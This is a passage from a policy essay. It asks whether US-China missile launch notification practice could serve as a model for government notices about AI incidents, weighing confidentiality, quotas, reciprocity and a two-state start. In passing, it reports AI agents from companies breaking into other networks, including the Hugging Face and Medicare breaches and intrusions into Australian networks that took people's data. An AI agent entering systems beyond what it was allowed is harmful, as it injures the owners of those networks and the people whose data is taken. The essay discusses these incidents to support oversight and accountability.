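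The limits are even clearer with military AI. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement includes this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. A satellite can detect a missile leaving its silo but not whether a person or a program gave the order. Notice of an exercise with autonomous drones would be easier to check, since the other side could at least see the drones.

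### Reasons to refuse, and some answers

Governments worry first about what a rival will learn from a notice. Launch agreements address this by using broad categories for sensitive details. The 1988 agreement, for instance, requires coordinates for the impact area but lets the sender stay vague about a submarine's position. An AI incident notice can likewise identify the victim's servers exactly while describing the model only as "an unreleased model in a hacking test." The victim's engineers don't need the model's size or training method, which a rival would most like to know.

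If agents got through a good defence, the port's engineers can learn something by studying how, even if the notice is vague. But they can do that without a notice, so the notice reveals little more than the company's identity.

The launch agreements also keep notices confidential, but this would protect Washington and Beijing less than it seems to, because each would be notifying the government it fears. Confidentiality could still help companies, since an executive may report sooner if the report will not appear in newspapers or a lawsuit. Launch practice offers no precedent for protecting private firms this way, because states gave the notices themselves. Aviation is a better model, since some countries protect pilots who promptly report their own mistakes. Legislators would have to balance any such protection for companies against the rights of people whose data the agents took.

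The fear of spurring a rival applies mainly to notices about training, which could help a saboteur and also persuade Beijing to speed up its own projects. Describing training runs only in broad categories wouldn't remove the risk of spurring Beijing, since news of a run is alarming in itself, so governments would do better to leave training out of a first agreement.

The agreement between Russia and China allows each side to leave a few missile launches unannounced. This works because each country can detect and count the other's launches. A similar allowance might make governments more willing to give advance notice of hacking tests, but nobody abroad can count American hacking tests, so other countries could not check a limit of two secret tests a year. A quota for unannounced incidents makes no sense, because it would allow each side a certain number of unexplained break-ins into the other's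 networks every year, and the notices exist to explain those break-ins.

Starting with two states is the launch-notice practice that carries over best to AI. American and Chinese companies build many of the strongest models, and the two governments have at least agreed that they want a channel. Politics in Washington also favors a two-state start. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed the dialogue with China but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan, and Trump has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI. The Chinese commentary account, by contrast, wanted more countries to have a voice. The positions were nearly reversed in the dispute over missile notices, where Washington asked for a rule for everyone and Beijing insisted on its own discretion, so China's preference for wider talks may last only as long as it expects to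 gain from them.

American interest could fade too. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in the AFP interview carried by The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve AI talks with China. If the lead narrowed, American officials might see an incident notice as helping a competitor.

A two-state agreement would have left out Australia. To fix this, each party could also promise to warn any third country whose networks its companies' AI agents had entered. This would require no new institution and no third country's signature.

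Reciprocity is harder. The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches both came from an American company, so at first most notices might go from Washington to Beijing. If none came back, American officials could not tell whether Chinese AI agents had caused no incidents, Chinese companies had missed them, or Beijing was hiding them. A satellite would answer that question for missiles. Governments could partly make up for the lack of such a check by sending regular messages even when they have nothing to report, much as the Hague Code asks members without missiles for a yearly declaration. Unlike silence, a government's monthly statement that its companies know of no such incident could later prove false, and officials would have to consider that before signing it.
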